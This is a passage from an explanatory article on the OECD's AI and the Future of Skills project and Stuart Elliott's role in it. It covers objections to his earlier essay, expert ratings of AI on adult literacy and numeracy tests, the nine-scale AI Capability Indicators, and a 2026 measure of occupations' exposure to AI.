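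He also acknowledged that he was relying on experts' opinions and had no working systems to test. According to the OECD, the experts pointed out that tests for people usually leave out abilities that nearly everyone has but machines may lack. As with O*NET's anchoring tasks, the same score can therefore imply fewer abilities in a computer than in a person, even if the experts agree on the score.

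The third limit is time. Companies often take decades to adopt a technology, and some technologies never spread widely. Elliott drew some comfort from this, since it gives governments time to prepare, but he noted that education is also slow to improve. The delay also makes his argument hard to check, because for some years steady employment would fit both his view and that of his critics. In 2023 the OECD found little evidence that AI was having a significant effect on jobs, BusinessLIVE reported, and suggested that it might be too early to see one.

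The main economic objection came from Daniel Goroff in *Skills for Future Workers*, a collection of replies to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology. He accused Elliott of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that there is a fixed amount of work for people and machines to divide. He cited a study by the economist James Bessen, who found that demand for bank tellers rose after cash machines arrived. The accusation is partly unfair, because Elliott had said that new work could replace old, and in the 2017 report he expected lower wages for some workers and fewer jobs for others, not unemployment for all of them. But the example does expose a weakness in his argument, because banks wanted more tellers even after a machine took over a central part of their work, and most tellers did not need to become much better readers.

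Goroff also pointed out that having a skill machines lack does not guarantee anyone a job, because an employer must want to pay for it. He was right, and Elliott's blog post had wrongly assumed otherwise. The essay mostly avoids this mistake by describing such skills as necessary for a work-based economy, without claiming they would be enough.

Stefan Wolter, an economist at the University of Bern, was closer to Elliott's view. He agreed that education was unlikely to protect most people, and he recalled a remark often attributed to the economist Robert Solow, that after the steam engine nobody would have hired horses even if they had worked for free. He also considered whether AI could make demanding tasks easier, opening them to less skilled workers, a possibility the essay had neglected. Wolter doubted that companies would pay these workers well when the expensive AI did the difficult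 part. He saw more hope in services that customers would rather buy from a person, a preference that comparisons of abilities cannot measure.

Elliott wanted psychologists, testing experts and educators to join the computer scientists and economists in studying all the main skills used at work. By October 2017 the OECD and the National Academies were developing a programme to do this. CERI's later project, AI and the Future of Skills, built on his report.

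## Leading the AI and the Future of Skills project, to 2026

The programme Elliott was planning in 2017 became CERI's AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS) project, which probably began in 2019 or 2020. A contributor to the OECD's first volume of project papers thanks the participants in an online expert meeting of October 2020, and in June 2025 the OECD described the project's main product, the AI Capability Indicators, as five years' work.

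The OECD's web page for the project, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, sets out two questions: which human capabilities will be too difficult for AI and robots to reproduce over the next few decades, and what education would allow most people to develop them? Both questions date back to Elliott's early studies. In June 2026 the page listed him as project manager and senior analyst, with eight colleagues. The German labour ministry supports the work through a wider OECD programme on AI and employment, and the European Union helped pay for the OECD (2025) technical report on the indicators.

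The group of experts also grew. According to the OECD, more than 60 computer scientists, psychologists and other specialists took part in assessments or gave advice for the project's second volume. Some have stayed for years. Arthur Graesser, one of the 11 experts who rated AI in 2016, did so again in 2021 and helped write the language scale published in 2025. Five of the 15 raters from 2021 later wrote scales. This gives the project continuity, but it also means a fairly small group has shaped several of its results.

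The OECD publishes the reports under its own name. The acknowledgements list Elliott as project lead, but Mila Staneva drafted the 2023 report and outside experts wrote the scales. This arrangement is much like the one at the National Research Council.

### The 2021 repeat of the adult skills test

In 2021 the project again asked computer scientists whether AI could answer the PIAAC questions. The assessment ran until mid-2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and the OECD published it in 2023. The team counted AI as able to answer a question if a majority of the experts thought it could.

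By this measure, AI could answer about 80 percent of the literacy questions, 25 percentage points more than in 2016. The experts largely agreed. The OECD attributed the improvement to language models such as GPT, which developers train on large amounts of text and then adapt to particular tasks. AI's expected results were close to those of an adult at Level 3, and 90 percent of adults score at or below that level. The OECD concluded in the abstract that AI could potentially outperform 90 percent of adults, but "match or outperform" would be more accurate because the 90 percent includes adults at Level 3.

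For numeracy, the OECD put the share of adults at or below AI's level at 57 to 88 percent. The range reflects the difficulty of the questions rather than a margin of error. On the easy and intermediate questions, AI's expected results resembled those of an adult at Level 2, and about 57 percent of adults are at that level or below. On the harder questions, they resembled those of an adult at Level 3, and 88 percent are at that level or below. The range is wide because nearly a third of adults are at Level 3.

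The experts also disagreed about what they were rating. Some imagined a separate, narrow program for each question. Others imagined one system that could reason mathematically and handle every question of this kind, and they gave lower ratings. Overall, the majority thought AI could solve about two-thirds of the test. AI compared better with people on the harder questions. A likely reason is that computers handle formal mathematics easily but, at the time, had trouble working out from words and pictures which calculation to do, even for some questions that people find easy.

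The OECD estimated that 59 percent of workers use literacy skills every day and are no more proficient than AI. For numeracy, the estimate was 27 to 44 percent. The literacy figure is close to Elliott's earlier 62 percent, but Level 3 was now the experts' main estimate of AI's literacy proficiency and no longer an upper bound.

The experts also predicted that AI would solve both tests completely by 2026. In literacy they were almost certainly right or very nearly right, since language models now routinely answer even questions like the one about the books. In numeracy, the leading models solve much harder mathematics than PIAAC contains and can read text, charts and photographs. But in June 2026 the project's page listed no third round that would show whether one system gets every question right. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD blog post by the project team from June 2025, says ChatGPT can outperform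 most 15-year-olds on PISA.

### From test questions to broad scales

A test that AI is about to solve completely cannot measure much further progress, and PIAAC covered too narrow a range of skills from the start. A reading or arithmetic score cannot show whether AI can manage a classroom of rowdy children, place a tile on a roof or negotiate a contract, to use the blog post's examples. The OECD now thinks tests designed for people are mainly useful as models for new tests of AI.

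The project considered other ways to describe AI. Computer scientists use benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing systems, but few outsiders know what a benchmark score means for practical work. Economists often divide occupations into tasks, but there are thousands of tasks, and a single one may need several skills that AI has mastered to different degrees. Anthropic, an AI company, has linked millions of conversations with its Claude models to the work tasks in O*NET. These data show what people use a chatbot for but leave out most physical work and much else that jobs require.

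The OECD chose instead to describe a few human abilities. It argued that these change little over time, so the same scales could remain useful as AI progressed.

### Nine abilities and five levels

The OECD published a beta version of the AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025. The indicators consist of nine scales, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that computer scientists solved long ago, and Level 5 covers everything people can do with the ability being measured.

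The table gives the OECD's ratings, with examples of the systems behind them.

| Ability | Rating | Typical systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Planning programs that follow explicit logical rules |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system |
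| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Large language models |
| Vision | 3 | Vision systems in high-end autonomous vehicles |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factory settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

("Metacognition" here means judging one's own knowledge and reasoning.)

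No single system achieved all nine ratings. AlphaZero received the Level 3 rating for creativity because it found surprising strategies, while the OECD considered language models typical of Level 2. In problem solving, older planning systems were at Level 2 because they outperform people at narrow tasks such as logistics. Language models could attempt problems stated in everyday language, a Level 3 ability, but the experts rated them at Level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle because they were so unreliable.

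The OECD's report defines a rating in two slightly different ways. In one chapter, a system must have most aspects of a level, consistently and reliably. In another, AI at a given level can simulate all aspects of the ability up to that point. The ratings follow the first, looser rule. They are all 2 or 3. Some clustering below the top was inevitable, because the lower levels describe what AI had already achieved and the upper levels describe what remained. A 3 in both vision and language does not mean that AI is equally close to people in both.

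A core group of 30 specialists worked with the OECD on the scales, and another 25 reviewed them in late 2024, some considering the whole framework and others a single ability. The number of authors varied widely between scales. According to the OECD, 14 people wrote the scale for social interaction, while the psychologist Christian Lebiere was the only named author for knowledge, learning and memory. Even so, one expert describing his own field for others to review is in a much better position than Elliott was in 2007.

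### How the language scale works

Graesser wrote the language scale with Yvette Graham and Swen Ribeiro. They considered six dimensions: how well a system handles meaning and style, whether it works with speech as well as text, how many languages it supports, what knowledge it can draw on, how it reasons, and how it learns.

A Level 1 system matches keywords in one language using human-written rules, typically for a simple web search. At Level 2, a system produces grammatical sentences, has some basic problem-solving ability and handles two forms of input or output, such as text and speech, in the best-resourced languages. Apple's assistant Siri is rated at the low end of this level. At Level 3, a system reliably interprets and expresses meaning, draws on several large bodies of text, and shows some logic and social reasoning. Level 4 adds an appropriate understanding of context, web-scale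 knowledge, languages with little written material, and continuous learning. A Level 5 system would also master humour and tone, think critically, and learn any language from little data.

To choose a rating, the authors reviewed tests from half of the roughly 40 types of task into which researchers divide the field, including translation and answering questions. They put the best language models at the bottom of Level 3. The models met most of that level's requirements, but they reasoned poorly, made up information and could not learn as they worked.

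Because the scale combines six dimensions in one number, a low rating does not necessarily mean poor language ability. Chatbots in 2024 were plainly capable of dialogue, a typical Level 4 task, but weaknesses in other dimensions kept them at Level 3. Similarly, a model could write better than almost anyone and still miss Level 5 because it does not learn continuously.

### Ratings from November 2024

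The experts finished their ratings in November 2024. They saw a preview of o1, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers, and decided it was still too unreliable to change the rating for problem solving. They left more advanced models of this kind, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, to a later edition, along with the AI agents released in 2025.

The problem-solving rating is the most clearly outdated. Level 3 includes problems in mathematics, science, medicine or engineering described in everyday terms, like the word problems in school and university exams. By late 2026 the leading models easily solve these and much harder ones. Level 3 also includes social and ethical reasoning, where there is less agreement about which answers are correct, but it is hard to see how language models could still be rated Level 1 on the kinds of problem they handle.

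The rating of 2 for metacognition also looks too low. The Level 5 example is an assistant that must find a file whose name refers to an eclipse, decide how close a match is good enough, and email the file to a colleague. An AI agent with access to a computer can now do that. But the general description of Level 5 is much more demanding and includes deciding when to delegate or abandon a long task. As with O*NET's anchoring tasks, success at one example does not show that an AI system has the rest of the ability.

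In knowledge, learning and memory, even the order of the levels is in doubt. AI models already do parts of scientific research, a typical Level 5 task, but most still don't retain what they learn from each interaction, which is a Level 4 ability. The ratings for manipulation and robotic intelligence are probably less out of date, since much of the fastest progress since 2024 has been in language models and agents built on them.

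### Objections and the OECD's replies

Several of the main objections come from the OECD's own reviewers and authors. The first is that the ratings rely on judgement. For vision, the authors examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found half at Level 2, only three at Level 4 and none at Level 5. They also collected opinions on 32 component abilities from the literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT, which is a less reassuring source. Creativity had no comprehensive test, so the authors relied on examples. The OECD replies that it uses whatever evidence exists and turns to experts only where tests are missing. That is a fair defence of a trial version, but the ratings appear side by side as if they were equally well supported.

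The human baselines also vary between scales. In creativity, Level 4 corresponds to the general population and Level 5 to world-class creators, whereas Level 5 in vision is ordinary human sight. The OECD has said it will either make the comparisons consistent or vary them deliberately. Hardly anyone would reach Level 5 in creativity, which matters for the OECD's suggestion that Level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities.

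The scales are also inconsistent about when AI will stop making things up. The knowledge scale places the solution at Level 5, but the metacognition scale places critical evaluation of what a system knows at Level 3. The OECD acknowledges the inconsistency and attributes it to its experts' different views of how hard the problem is.

Slow updating is the most damaging objection, because the OECD promised a tool that would keep up with AI. In 2025 it announced four steps:

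- a first update of the ratings at the beginning of 2026;
- a panel of experts, modelled on a University of Chicago survey of economists, that would answer questions every month from 2026;
- a study in 2026 of research plans that might lead to breakthroughs;
- a workshop in 2026 on new tests, with development to follow in 2027.

The OECD opened an online repository where researchers can submit benchmarks. In June 2026, however, the project's page showed no updated ratings, expert panel, breakthrough study or test workshop, and in July the OECD still called the indicators a beta. Some of this work may have gone on out of public view, but a first update planned for early 2026 had not appeared by the middle of the year.

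The technical report addresses some early feedback and includes a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta. Bortolaso's (2025) summary on a European Union website, *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, counts the consciousness scale as a tenth indicator and describes an "AI Catch-Up Index" for linking the scales to occupations.

### The 2026 measure of occupations' exposure to AI

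The OECD published a full measure of this kind on 26 May 2026. It compares what AI can do in each of the nine abilities with the requirements of about 900 occupations, and calculates an "AI Capability Gap". A small gap means high exposure. The OECD intends the measure to help with questions about the next five to ten years, but the gap describes current AI.

InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reported results for several large groups. Six of these groups also appeared in Elliott's 2007 pilot, so a rough comparison is possible.

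| Occupational group | Displacement by 2030, projected in 2007 (%) | AI Capability Gap, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 90 | 0.8 |
| Production | 53 | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 88 | 2.5 |
| Sales | 93 | 2.6 |
| Education | 74 | 5.8 |
| Legal | 6 | 5.8 |

The two studies have similar results for office work and law but very different results for education. The new measure includes social ability, which the pilot lacked, and teaching is now among the most protected groups. Only community and social service has a larger gap with AI, at 6.4. Billing clerks, bookkeepers and data entry workers have gaps at or near zero, while judges, psychiatrists, firefighters and chief executives have some of the largest.

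InvestmentNews reported that if AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, high exposure would spread to computing and mathematics, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences. The OECD presented this as a scenario, but if the measure uses the ratings of November 2024, as the lack of an update suggests, part of it has probably already happened. For example, AI agents can now complete many software tasks by themselves.

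The measure does not predict job losses, as Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* points out. *Workers’ exposure to AI*, a research brief from 2026, makes a similar point about all such measures, which estimate what employers could technically automate but not whether doing so would be profitable. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, based on surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries in 2026, found no widespread displacement, but did find that early-career and low-skilled workers appeared to be at greater risk.

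The catalogue entry for the exposure paper names only the OECD as author. Elliott managed the project that presents the measure as its own, but it is unclear how much of the paper he wrote. His OECD biography for a 2026 conference on AI and work lists him as a speaker. The latest presentation on the project's page dates from January 2024, and the 2025 blog post is written on behalf of the team. The 2018 essay is still his fullest public argument under his own name.
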